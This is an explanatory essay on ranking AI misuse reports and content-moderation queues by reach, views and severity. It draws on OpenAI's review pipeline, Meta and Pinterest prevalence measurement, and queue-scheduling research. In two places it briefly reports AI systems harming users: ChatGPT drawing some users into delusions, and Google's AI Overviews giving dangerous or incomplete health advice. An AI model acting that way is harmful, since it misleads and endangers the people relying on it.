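# Using reach and engagement as proxies for harm when triaging AI misuse and incidents

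## What reach, engagement, harm and triage mean

Companies that run social networks and AI systems receive far more signs of possible harm than their staff can examine. Triage means deciding which flagged cases staff examine first and which they don't examine at all. Social networks have long relied on counts of how many people saw a post, shared it or complained about it. AI companies now have a similar queue of suspicious accounts, worrying outputs and reported incidents, and some of them have adopted the same kinds of counts.

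Suppose a reviewer receives two cases at the same time. One is a misleading AI-made video that a million people have watched. The other is a private conversation in which a chatbot user appears to be planning an attack. Similar cases were reported in 2026. Lead Stories' *FAKE UNN Video of Kerch Strait Bridge Is NOT Real Footage* (2026) reports that three detection tools found AI-generated content in a viral video of the bridge collapsed. Park (박) (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, describes how a Florida man was arrested after he repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend and OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, reported him to the FBI.

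With only these two items to review, most people would open the conversation before the video. That is probably right, since reading it takes minutes and a life may depend on it. The choice is less obvious in a real queue, where the video sits among thousands of conversations that mention violence, most of them from people who are writing a thriller, following the news or letting off steam. The reviewer needs a rule for what to open first, and that rule has to be based on quantities that are easy to confuse with one another.

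### Counting people and weighing harm

Reach is the number of people who see or hear a piece of content, or the number of views it gets, which can be higher because one person can watch a clip five times. Neither count is the number of victims. A million people can watch a fake video of a bridge collapse, and nearly all of them will be unharmed. A forged recording can get someone fired even if only her employer hears it, and she may never have heard it herself. Published totals have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content, but neither figure is a count of children.

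Engagement is what people do in response to content, such as liking, sharing, commenting or rating an answer. Someone who scrolls past a post adds to its reach but not to its engagement.

Prevalence is measured across a whole service, while reach is measured for a single item. On a platform, prevalence is the share of all views that go to content breaking the rules; for a chatbot, it is the share of conversations or users showing a given problem. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the usual method is to label a random sample and extrapolate the rule-breaking fraction to the rest. This gives a share of content, which can be converted to a share of views by weighting each item by its exposure. The weighting matters because a post may have one viewer or millions. A company can use prevalence to see that a problem is growing, but a reviewer can't use it to choose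 which of two cases to open.

Severity is how bad the harm is for each person who suffers it, and likelihood is the chance that it happens. Trust and safety professionals generally assess risk on both. TSPA notes that the most common kinds of abuse, such as spam, are not the most severe, and that the most severe are generally rarer, which matters for any ranking by counts. Reviewers who assume a harm is likely because it would be severe will spend their time on far-fetched cases, and those who assume a harm is minor because it is unlikely will miss the rare conversation that is serious.

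Expected harm combines these quantities:

expected harm = probability that harm occurs × number of people harmed × severity for each

To compare the two cases with invented numbers, suppose a death counts as 1 on the severity scale. The video has a 10% chance of doing harm, and if it does, 20,000 of its million viewers each suffer something minor (a bad night, a wasted journey) that rates one millionth of a death. Its expected harm is 0.1 × 20,000 × 0.000001, or 0.002. The conversation has a 1% chance of ending in an attack that kills four people, so its expected harm is 0.04, twenty times as much. But if the false news sets off a panic and the harm to each affected viewer rates one ten-thousandth of a death, the video's expected harm rises to 0.2 and the order flips. The ranking changes because of a judgment about severity, which the view count doesn't measure and which can change while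 the count stays at a million.

Nobody knows these probabilities, and it is strange to compare a bad night with a death. These problems explain the appeal of a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Count-based triage ranks cases by views, users, reactions, reports or news articles, using these counts as proxies for expected harm. It works to the extent that the other terms in the product stay roughly the same from case to case, or move in the same direction as the count.

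A policy violation is not the same as a harm. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a threat and then deletes it has broken the rules but hurt nobody. A chatbot can also do harm that no rule yet covers. OpenAI used AI judges to look for faults across millions of conversations and found that most of the problems they identified also broke its written rules for how models should behave. It still saw a use in starting from the effect on the user, because that can expose places where the rules give less guidance. Some of the faults appeared to be imperceptible to users, who could hardly have complained about them.

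### From an automated flag to a police referral

Reviewers' time is scarce. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *Rapidly scaling online storage to serve over 1 billion ChatGPT users*, an engineering post from September 2026. To show the scale, assume that software flags one user in 100,000 each week and that each case takes fifteen minutes to review. Reviewers would then face 10,000 cases a week, which would keep more than sixty people busy full time, not counting any investigations or appeals. The OpenAI team that reads such messages is tiny and cannot keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

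OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) is the fullest public outline of how a case moves through the company. At each stage someone has to choose what to handle first, though OpenAI does not always present this as a choice.

1. Someone decides what to look for. This happens before any case exists, and it can outweigh everything after it. During a period when ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, child exploitation material and foreign influence operations (covert efforts to sway another country's opinion or politics). They were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A case of that kind did not rank low in the queue. It never entered the queue.

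2. Software flags accounts and conversations. The tools include classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Wherever a tool produces a score, someone must set the score that triggers a flag. A low threshold catches more real plans and buries them among more thrillers.

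3. Trained staff review the flag in context. They look at the exchange itself, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, because software can pick up a worrying signal and miss the intent behind it. This is the point at which a reviewer has to open one case before another, and OpenAI's account contains no rule for the order. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, does describe some sorting by subject: conversations in which a user plans to harm others go to "specialized pipelines" and a small team with the power to ban accounts.

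4. The reviewer decides. The case may be harmless, or low enough in risk to move down the list, or it may need a closer look. If the user has committed an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once, which can extend to the person's other accounts and to blocking new ones. Users can appeal, and appeals take up reviewers' time too.

5. Investigators take a small number of cases further. These are cases with signs of serious real-world harm, and the investigators assess the overall risk using what the company calls "structured criteria". Someone has to decide which cases earn this treatment, usually on the strength of a much shorter reading.

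6. The company may tell the police, when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. It made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported.

At the third and fourth stages, the reviewer decides whether the activity violates OpenAI's policies and whether it indicates that the user may carry out an act of violence. OpenAI words these as separate questions, and a yes to one does not settle the other. Banning the user addresses the policy violation but does little to prevent violence if he already has a weapon and a plan, and it may stop the company from seeing what he does next.

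Some of these choices have lately moved from people to software. Under changes that OpenAI announced at the end of October 2026, ChatGPT can automatically end a chat that shows signs of someone fixating on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such endings, Constantin reported. In a post about its dispute with the *New York Times* over users' privacy, OpenAI proposed a longer-term plan for fully automated detection, with only "serious misuse and critical risks" reaching a small team of human reviewers. Its examples were threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and cybersecurity threats. This is a fairly strict triage rule that sorts cases by severity, without regard to audience size.

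### A post has an audience, an answer has a reader

Counting views makes sense for platforms because a post is a fixed piece of content that many people see. The platform delivers the post to each viewer, so it can log every delivery, and many kinds of harm, such as that from a false rumour, happen because people see the post. The formulas platforms build on their delivery logs vary, but they all start from the number of viewers, which may be ten for one post and ten million for another.

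A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so nearly all of a day's answers would tie if ranked by reach. Reach therefore varies too little to rank private answers, whether or not it is also biased or noisy.

Readers differ in what they do with the answer. They may follow it as advice about a medicine, run it as code on other people's machines, or use it as a plan. The number of people harmed then depends on events outside the conversation, which the AI company mostly cannot see. The same is true of the fake video. It may be a very small case for the company whose model made it, with one user and a few requests, but a large one for the other firm, on whose platform it gets a million views. The AI company learns of those views only if it goes looking or reads the news.

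Triage also requires deciding what counts as one case. A post is an obvious unit, but a chatbot case could be a message, a conversation or a user's whole history, and the choice affects what reviewers can see. A question about a gym's opening hours is harmless on its own but looks different after a month of messages about a woman who trains there. OpenAI notes that one message may seem innocent when a pattern across conversations does not, and it has tried to give its models some memory of such patterns through short safety summaries. In its tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures measure how the model replies, not which cases a reviewer sees, but they are some evidence that the longer unit contains information missing from a single message.

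### Three tests of a metric

If counts are only proxies, they need to be tested for validity, reliability and robustness to strategic actors. These tests come from *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content* (Resnick, Wu and Park, 2023), a University of Michigan paper that used them to judge measures like the one the company TrustLab devised for social platforms. TrustLab's contractors search a platform for sensitive topics, human raters label the top five results as harmful or not, and the score is the fraction labelled harmful. TrustLab paid for the assessment, but the university was free to publish it.

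Validity is whether a metric measures what it is supposed to measure. Seemingly small rating errors can make a metric invalid. In the researchers' example, half the items in a collection are harmful, and raters recognise a harmful item 70% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time. The share of items labelled "harmful" is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40%, instead of the true 50%. Calibration corrects this by having many raters label a training sample, treating the majority verdict as the truth, and calculating how likely an item is to be harmful given a single rater's label. Here, an item labelled "harmful" has an 87.5% chance of being harmful, and one labelled "harmless" has a 25% chance. Weighting these probabilities by the share of items with each label gives the correct estimate, 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.5.

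Calibration is not enough for triage, because it corrects the total without revealing which items the raters got wrong. The company could publish an accurate prevalence figure even if a quarter of the items its raters had passed as harmless were harmful. Triage requires putting individual cases in roughly the right order, especially near the top, and a metric can be accurate enough on average to measure prevalence without doing this.

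A measure is reliable if repeating the same process gives about the same answer. Resnick and colleagues suggest checking this by repeating the searches with different people, collecting several labels for each item, and seeing how much the results vary. View counts are very reliable because anyone who reads the counter gets the same number, whereas two reviewers may well disagree about whether a user means what he writes. This is a real advantage and probably a large part of why counts are so popular, but it doesn't make them a valid measure of harm.

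A metric is robust to strategic actors if they can't shift it without changing the thing it measures. The researchers draw a comparison with Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel engines to switch on emission controls during emissions tests. A platform might similarly identify TrustLab's contractors, whose accounts search a lot but rarely browse, post or like anything, and show them cleaner results. Or it might clean up the results only for searches it expects. One check is to add new searches on the same topics each time and see whether the familiar ones return suspiciously cleaner results than the new ones.

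In that example the strategic actor is the platform, but in triage it can also be the person under review. How much the test constrains that person depends on what he wants. A propagandist who keeps his view counts low to escape notice loses some of the audience he wanted, while someone planning an attack alone loses nothing by scoring low on reach, because he never wanted an audience.

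## How social platforms count views and order their review queues

In May 2018 Facebook published, for the first time, the figures it used internally to judge how well it enforced its content rules. The company's vice president of analytics, Alex Schultz, in *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, explained the thinking behind them with what he called a conceptual formula:

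total impact = views of violating content × impact of violating content per view

This is nearly the same product as expected harm, with views in place of people harmed and impact per view in place of severity. The formula omits probability because it only covers posts that do break the rules.

Schultz thought views were "relatively easy to count" but impact was hard to measure. He asked how much worse, as a percentage, it is to see graphic violence than hate speech, and how anyone could compare terrorist propaganda with images of child abuse. He concluded that "we can't numerically compare their impact". Facebook could instead sort harms into categories and deal with some before others, which he accepted was partly subjective. For example, Facebook would remove a naked image in any case, but if a man had posted it to take revenge on a woman who had left him, the company would move it up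 the removals queue, much as an emergency room takes the most critical patients first.

Facebook's formula had two terms, severity and views, but Facebook had a number only for views. It used its judgment of severity to decide which cases to review first, and it used views to calculate the prevalence figure it published. By views alone, a revenge image and an ordinary nude with the same audience rank equally.

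Views can be a reasonable proxy for harm within a single category of abuse. Facebook calculated prevalence separately for each category, and if all posts in a category are about equally severe, the harm each one does depends mainly on how many times people see it. Schultz said that a piece of hate speech people see a million times in ten minutes is far worse than one they see ten times in thirty minutes. He was arguing against judging the company on how fast it removes posts, and he seems right about that. Views are a weaker proxy in broader categories, where severity varies more. "Nudity" covered both ordinary nude images and those posted for revenge, and Schultz himself said the second kind was worse.

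A year later Facebook stated the premise more strongly: "The way content causes harm on the internet is by being seen." It compared prevalence to the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in air. The comparison is good for measurement, but air-quality regulators also have health studies showing how much damage a given concentration does, and Facebook had no equivalent studies for prevalence.

Prevalence has an advantage over counting the posts a company removes. People may see a bad post because nobody detected it in time, because it sat in the review queue, because a reviewer made the wrong call, or because nobody ever noticed it. A count of removals leaves out the last two cases completely, while a sample of views includes all four. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), an outside advisory group found prevalence and two other published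 metrics to be reasonable ways of measuring violations. The group was assessing how to measure rule-breaking, which is narrower than harm.

### Drawing a sample of views

To estimate prevalence, a platform randomly samples views from its log and has someone label the post behind each one. The estimate is the fraction of sampled views that landed on a post breaking the rules. A post with a million views is therefore a million times more likely to come up than a post with one. Schultz called this "a good thing", and it is good for estimating exposure. If the platform sampled posts instead, most of the labelling would go to material that hardly anyone looked at.

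Suppose a small platform has 1,000 posts and 10 million views in a day. Ten posts break the rules, which is 1% of posts. Nine of them get 100 views each and the tenth gets 100,000, so prevalence is 100,900 out of 10 million, also about 1%. If reviewers catch the tenth post after 1,000 views, prevalence falls to about 0.02%, a drop of more than fiftyfold, even though users posted the same amount of bad content. Catching the other nine would barely change the figure, so a team judged on prevalence has much more reason to look for the tenth post than for the rest.

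A sample gives a range and not an exact value. If staff label 10,000 randomly drawn views and find 20 on violating posts, the estimate is 0.2%. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range built so that about 95 in 100 repeated samples would capture the true share, extends on each side by

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the estimated share and n the number of labels. Here that comes to about 0.09 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11% to 0.29%. Since the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving the range takes four times as many labels. (For very rare violations the sample may contain none at all, and then it can only give an upper limit.)

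Meta, Facebook's parent company, also publishes ranges. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, or about one view in 500. That was up from 0.15% to 0.16% at the end of 2025, which Meta attributed to world events. Adult nudity and sexual activity fell over the same period, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. Each range is 0.01 percentage points wide, and plain random sampling would need about three million labels to produce an interval that narrow around 0.2%.

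A narrow range accounts for sampling error but not for changes in how people label content. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), for example, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta thought the apparent rise came from better reviewer training and new review procedures, so users may have seen about as much nudity as before. In the same update, Meta announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, so the labelling has changed again since.

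Prevalence also doesn't measure how views of violating content are spread across users. If 1,000 users each view 1,000 posts and prevalence is 0.2%, there are 2,000 violating views. Everyone may have seen two violating posts, or ten people may have seen 200 each, and the second case looks much more alarming if the posts encourage self-harm. The Integrity Institute's *Metrics and Transparency Summary*, a draft by an organisation of trust and safety professionals, calls published prevalence figures inadequate partly for this kind of reason. It recommends that platforms also publish the reach of harmful content over 7, 30 and 90 days, and the number of users who had no harmful exposures, one, two and so on.

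### Pinterest's daily measurement

The most detailed recent account of such a system comes from Pinterest, the image-sharing site. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that the company had run daily for over a year. It addresses the two expensive parts of measuring prevalence, which are finding enough rare violations to count and labelling them.

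For the first part, Pinterest draws risky-looking items more often than their views alone would justify. Each item gets a weight:

weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from the models Pinterest already uses to enforce its rules, and the small constant ε keeps items with very low scores in the draw. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk affect selection. When both are zero, every item is about equally likely to be drawn. When ν is 1 and γ is zero, an item's chance is roughly proportional to its views, as in the simple method. When both are 1, it is roughly proportional to views times risk.

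The system then picks a fixed number of items from a stream of billions of views a day, without holding the whole stream in memory. For each item, it generates a random number between 0 and 1, takes its negative logarithm and divides that by the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to stay in the sample, but any item can be selected.

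Favoring pins with high risk scores would on its own badly inflate the estimate, because it fills the sample with suspicious material. Pinterest corrects for this by dividing each draw by its probability of selection. If two pins have the same number of views and one has a risk score nine times the other's, it is drawn about nine times as often, but each draw counts for a ninth as much. The risk score therefore affects the estimate's precision without biasing it. Over a year of production runs, Dobi and colleagues found that this sampling turned up 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. The daily estimates can be somewhat jumpy, because a violating item that the risk model scored as low-risk is rarely drawn but counts for a lot when it is, so a handful of such items can move a day's figure.

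A language model that can read images does the labelling. It takes the picture or video frames, the title and other text, and a policy description checked by subject experts, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model must meet a minimum standard on a set of items labelled by the experts. After launch, people check a random sample of each day's output. On such expert-labelled sets, the model came within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy and about 0.5% of their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are real violations with the share of real violations that get flagged. Its labels cost about 95% less than human ones and arrive in under a day, whereas human review took days to weeks.

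Those comparisons are encouraging, but matching human reviewers is a weaker standard than it sounds when violations are rare. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.2% and the labeller catches 90% of violations while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless views. The measured figure is then 0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.01, or about 1.18%, nearly six times the truth. If real prevalence doubled, the measured figure would rise by only about 15%. There is a standard correction:

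true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

With these numbers it returns 0.2%. Dobi and colleagues describe the correction as optional and prefer to leave the main metric uncorrected and watch the error rates over time. They don't publish the false positive rates or the prevalence levels, which Pinterest treats as confidential for sensitive policies. They say that for many policies the labelling and the mix of topics cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error does, and that more labels won't help when the labels are the problem.

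Pinterest's staff use prevalence to watch trends. With between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day in each policy area, they can reliably detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% from the usual level, and a larger shift triggers an alert to an engineer. They can also use the same sample to break prevalence down by country, by the age of the content or by where on the site people saw it. Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so it seems to measure something that reports miss. Dobi and colleagues leave user reach, the number of daily users who saw at least one violating item, to future work.

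### How a post reaches a reviewer

Platforms use queues to decide which posts reviewers see first. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model scores each new post. The platform removes posts that score above an upper threshold, leaves up those below a lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers, because their judgment is most likely to change the outcome for those posts. The paper cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, which works out to about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

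*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes software that Facebook researchers built to simulate the company's review system. In that system, each item for review becomes a job, which someone's report or a classifier can create. Two people reporting the same post at different times can create two jobs. Similar jobs, such as suspected hate speech from one region, go into the same queue, and queues belong to larger groups called segments. When a reviewer becomes free, the system chooses a segment, then a queue that the reviewer has the skills for, then a job within it.

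Small changes in workload have large effects when reviewers are nearly always busy. In one of the paper's examples, moving a queue to reviewers in Texas would raise the share of time they are busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343, about seven times as long. This example assumes there are enough reviewers to keep up. Where posts arrive faster than people can review them, the queue never empties, and the ranking determines which posts go unreviewed.

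Facebook used to work through reports roughly in the order they came in. By August 2020, King and Gotimer, in *How We Review Content*, could describe a system that ranked posts by how far they were spreading, how severe the harm was and how likely they were to break the rules. They were frank about one consequence, which was that teams would be "less likely to review lower severity reports that aren't being widely seen". The same factors are still on the page where Meta explains its priorities, last updated in November 2024, each with a question to define it:

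- Severity: how likely is the content to lead to harm, online or offline?
- Virality: how quickly are people sharing it?
- Likelihood of violating: how likely is it that the content really breaks the rules?

Meta's definition of severity is a little unusual because it is based on how likely harm is, while severity normally means how bad the harm would be. A threat that is unlikely to be carried out but would be fatal if it were could score low under Meta's definition and high under the usual one. The second factor is a rate of sharing, so a post that got a million views but has stopped spreading could rank below one that is starting to spread quickly. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent further views, because reviewers can't undo past ones.

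Meta says that under the older approach, reviewers spent too much time on mild or plainly harmless reports and too little on the most severe content. It doesn't publish how it weighs the three factors. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by Meta staff, describes part of this process, in which the company combines many risk models, some written by hand and some learned from data, into a single ranking score.

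### Three ways to rank a queue by violating views

In *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025, revised November 2026), Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues set out three formulas for the score. They ask how to keep down the total number of views that violating posts collect while waiting for review.

The table applies each formula to three invented posts. Post A is 95% likely to break the rules, had 10 views yesterday and will probably get 50 more. Post B is 50% likely to break them, had 10,000 views yesterday and will get perhaps 2,000 more. Post C is 2% likely to break them and had 1,000 views yesterday, but a model predicts a million more.

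| Rule | Score | Associated with | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pViolating | probability of violation | LinkedIn | **0.95** | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Velocity | probability × views in the last period | Meta | 9.5 | **5,000** | 20 |
| pIV | probability × predicted remaining views | Meta's QUEST simulator | 47.5 | 1,000 | **20,000** |

Each rule sends the reviewer to a different post. The first does not account for audience size. The second assumes that future views will resemble past views, which is wrong for B because almost everyone likely to see it already has. The third uses predicted views, but it can send reviewers to posts like C that are almost certainly harmless and might reach an enormous audience. Gocmen and colleagues say all three rules are used in practice, although for the third they cite only the simulation paper in which it appears.

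They also found a subtler fault, which they show with a text post and two videos. The numbers are the violating views each post is expected to collect in a period if nobody reviews it.

| Post | Period 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Blue video | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Red video | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 27 |

One text post and one video arrive in each period, and reviewers have time to review only one post. The video is equally likely to be blue or red, and nobody can tell which until its second period. The velocity rule picks the new video because its velocity is 3 and the text post's is 2. The rule based on remaining views also picks the video, because it can expect 15 more views (half of 3 plus half of 27) and the text post can expect 10. Reviewers therefore open every video on arrival and never reach the text posts, each of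 which gets all 10 of its views. Half of the reviews go to blue videos that were about to stop getting views.

Waiting is better. Reviewers leave each new video alone for one period, which allows a harm of 3. If it turns out red, they review it then, before it can do any more damage. If it turns out blue, they skip it and review the new text post. Half of the text posts now get a review and the other half still cause a harm of 10 each, so the average harm per period is 3 + 5, or 8, compared with 10 before. Reviewers do no extra work, but they have better information when they choose.

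### Putting a price on a reviewer's time

Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a rule by borrowing a standard puzzle about a skier who doesn't know how many days she will ski and must decide each morning whether to rent skis or buy them. Leaving a post in the queue is like renting, because the post gets more views each period, which count as a loss. Reviewing it is like buying, because it ends those losses but uses up a slot that could have gone to another post. The loss from using the slot is the number of views its next-best use would have prevented.

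In the example, the price of a review slot is 10, because the alternative is always another text post. The rule scores each post by its cost now plus its expected future cost, but caps any future cost at the price of a slot, because reviewers can pay that price later to stop a post that turns out to be expensive. A new text post scores 2 + 8, or 10. A new video scores 3 plus half of 10, or 8, because the possible 24 in later periods counts as only 10. A video that has just turned out red scores 6 + 10, or 16. The review order is therefore red video, text post, new video, which is the same policy that saved money above.

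The version for real platforms, called HOARC, is almost as simple:

score = probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, capped at γ)

Here γ is the cap. Setting it to zero gives the velocity rule, and removing it gives something close to the rule based on remaining views. The cap also makes prediction easier, because a few enormous hits make uncapped view counts very hard to predict. In the paper's tests, the prediction model's typical error was about 1.87 million views without a cap and 416,000 with one.

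They tested the rule in a simulation with the daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos, the least popular of which had 18 views and the most popular more than 509 million. They set the cap at about 9.9 million views, which only 1% of the videos in their training data exceeded, and varied the number of reviewers so that they could check between 1% and 20% of incoming videos. HOARC led to at least 3.6% fewer violating views than the velocity and remaining-views rules. A platform using it could hold violating views at the same level with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours, a large saving for a company with tens of thousands of reviewers.

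Gocmen and colleagues used real view counts but simulated the violations. They gave each video a random probability of breaking the rules, spread evenly from 0 to 1, so on average half of the videos were violations, regardless of popularity. They say they didn't formally test whether breaking the rules and going viral are independent. If posts that break the rules spread faster than similar posts that don't, the scores will be inaccurate. The gains held up with deliberately distorted probabilities and with artificial data made to resemble ordinary users' posts, but were smaller with data made to resemble advertising. Two of the four authors work at Meta, which also helped fund the research. That probably explains why the problem looks so much like a real platform's, but it is also a reason to want a live trial by someone else. A version of the rule given the future view counts did far better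 than HOARC, so much of the remaining improvement depends on better predictions, and some of it can't be achieved because nobody can foresee what will go viral.

### Where severity enters the ranking

All of these rules are meant to reduce the number of violating views. In the paper, each view of a violating post counts as 1, whatever the violation. Suppose that post A, which had 10 views yesterday, gives a woman's home address and urges people to go there, and that post B is an advert for fake sunglasses. The velocity rule puts B first by a factor of more than 500, and HOARC by more than 100. A platform could adopt HOARC, cut its violating views by 3.6% and still do more harm than before, if the views it prevented were mostly of adverts like B.

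This comes from the choice of objective, not from the mathematics. In the general model, the penalty for leaving a post waiting can be any number, so a platform could multiply views by a severity weight and run the same rule. It would then need the weights, which are the numerical comparisons Schultz said Facebook couldn't make. Gocmen and colleagues follow industry practice in their choice of objective. They note that Meta judges its moderation by prevalence, and that YouTube and Snapchat use a similar measure, the violative view rate.

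Leaving severity out of the velocity rule may matter less inside a real company than on paper. If threats and counterfeit goods sit in separate queues, the rule is never used to rank one against the other, and the system can account for severity when it chooses between queues. Facebook's system worked roughly this way in the QUEST paper, four years before the scheduling paper. Makhijani and colleagues list severity among the attributes that define a segment. They also propose a measure called review value, the rate of bad experiences that a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. They suggest a simple version based on predicted views, severity and review time, but don't say how to score severity. Under this version, if two posts had the same audience, a severe one that was quick to review would rank above a mild one that took longer.

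One simulation compared two ways for a platform to order reviews across three segments, A, B and C, with most of the valuable jobs in A and C. The first strategy worked through A, then B, then C. The second gave 60% of requests to A and C together and 40% to B. With few reviewers, the strict order achieved more total review value because nearly all the effort went to A. With more reviewers, the split did better because the valuable jobs in C no longer had to wait for B. A strict ranking can also leave a low-priority queue with no reviewers if they are qualified to work on a higher-priority one.

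Another experiment boosted viral posts about civic matters, health and Covid-19. Each post's score was its predicted views multiplied by a boost that depended on how likely the post was to be about one of these subjects. A boost setting of 4 achieved at least half of the possible improvement in coverage of those subjects, with only a modest loss in coverage of widely viewed posts in general. So a queue can move somewhat away from ranking by views alone without missing many more of the widely viewed posts. But this boost was for topic, which a classifier can recognise much more easily than severity. A post's severity isn't known until someone reviews it, as Makhijani and colleagues say, so the queue has to rely on a guess.

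A score that multiplies severity by predicted views also gives zero to any post that nobody is expected to see, however severe it is. One remedy is to add a constant to predicted views. Another, which the QUEST paper uses for urgent reports with deadlines, is to add an amount that grows with waiting time to the probability that reviewers will need to escalate the case. Giving waiting time more weight reduced missed deadlines but slowed the handling of cases that did need escalation. The three view-based rules have no term for waiting time. In the simulation with YouTube videos, a video that reviewers never reached left the queue when its recorded views ran out.

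## When the number of people exposed does track harm

The platforms' view-based ranking rules assume that preventing views prevents harm. Written out as an argument for reviewing the most-viewed likely violations first, the assumption has four premises:

1. Content harms people by being seen.
2. Within a category of content, each view does about the same amount of harm.
3. Harms add up across viewers, so enough small ones can outweigh a large one.
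4. Reviewers can know or predict views in time to prevent them.

If all four premises are true, reviewers prevent the most harm by first reviewing the likely violation that they expect to get the most further views. Facebook's 2018 formula, which multiplied views by impact per view, follows the same reasoning. Each premise is false in some cases, but for some kinds of harm all four hold well enough that ignoring view counts would be a serious mistake.

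### A small risk to a million people

The best case for counting the people exposed comes from public health. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that slightly reducing a small risk for very many people often prevents more illness than greatly reducing a large risk for a few. John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* mentions minimum alcohol prices and routine statins as policies that people defend on these grounds.

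If a million people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a disease, about 100 of them will get it. If a thousand people each have a 1 in 100 chance, about 10 will, even though each of them is in 100 times as much danger. Cutting the larger group's risk by only a fifth would prevent about 20 cases, twice as many as protecting the smaller group completely.

In one of Rose's examples, the risk of Down's syndrome was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 for those aged 40 to 44. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies, so they had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13%. Rose called the general result the prevention paradox, because a measure that greatly benefits a population may do almost nothing for any particular person in it.

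This matters for triage because reviewers look at one case at a time. A conversation in which the user has a 1 in 100 chance of serious harm looks alarming, while an answer that gives each reader a 1 in 10,000 chance looks fine and may still look fine after a careful second reading. The reviewer needs to know how many people read the answer to tell that it is the worse case.

Rare or small harms from a remedy also add up when it reaches many people. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though fatal complications occurred in only about one patient in 1,000 each year. A company that withdraws a mostly helpful answer from millions of people could likewise do more harm than it prevents.

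### Health errors in AI search summaries

Google's AI Overviews are summaries written by its Gemini model and shown above the ordinary search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put their audience at 2.5 billion people a month. With an audience that large, an error can do a lot of harm even if it hurts only a small share of the people who read it.

The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) described a summary that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called "really dangerous". EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* said the advice was not wrong but lacked crucial context, since patients who follow it may eat too little during treatment. Other summaries gave normal ranges for liver tests but left out factors such as age, sex and ethnicity, according to Android Authority's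 *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Someone with liver disease could have taken a result within the range as a sign that they were healthy.

If five million people read the liver summary and one in 100,000 puts off treatment and becomes seriously ill as a result, 50 people are harmed. The other readers have no reason to complain, and the 50 may never connect their illness with a search they did months earlier.

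Nobody has measured the real figure, but there are estimates of how often the summaries are wrong. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the AI start-up Oumi checked 4,326 searches for the *New York Times* and found 85% of the summaries correct with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Google said the study had "serious holes". At five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, a 9% error rate would mean some 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search produced a summary. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) points out that not every search does, so the figure is an upper limit on errors at that error rate. It is also a poor measure of harm, because it includes harmless errors such as a wrong release date for a film.

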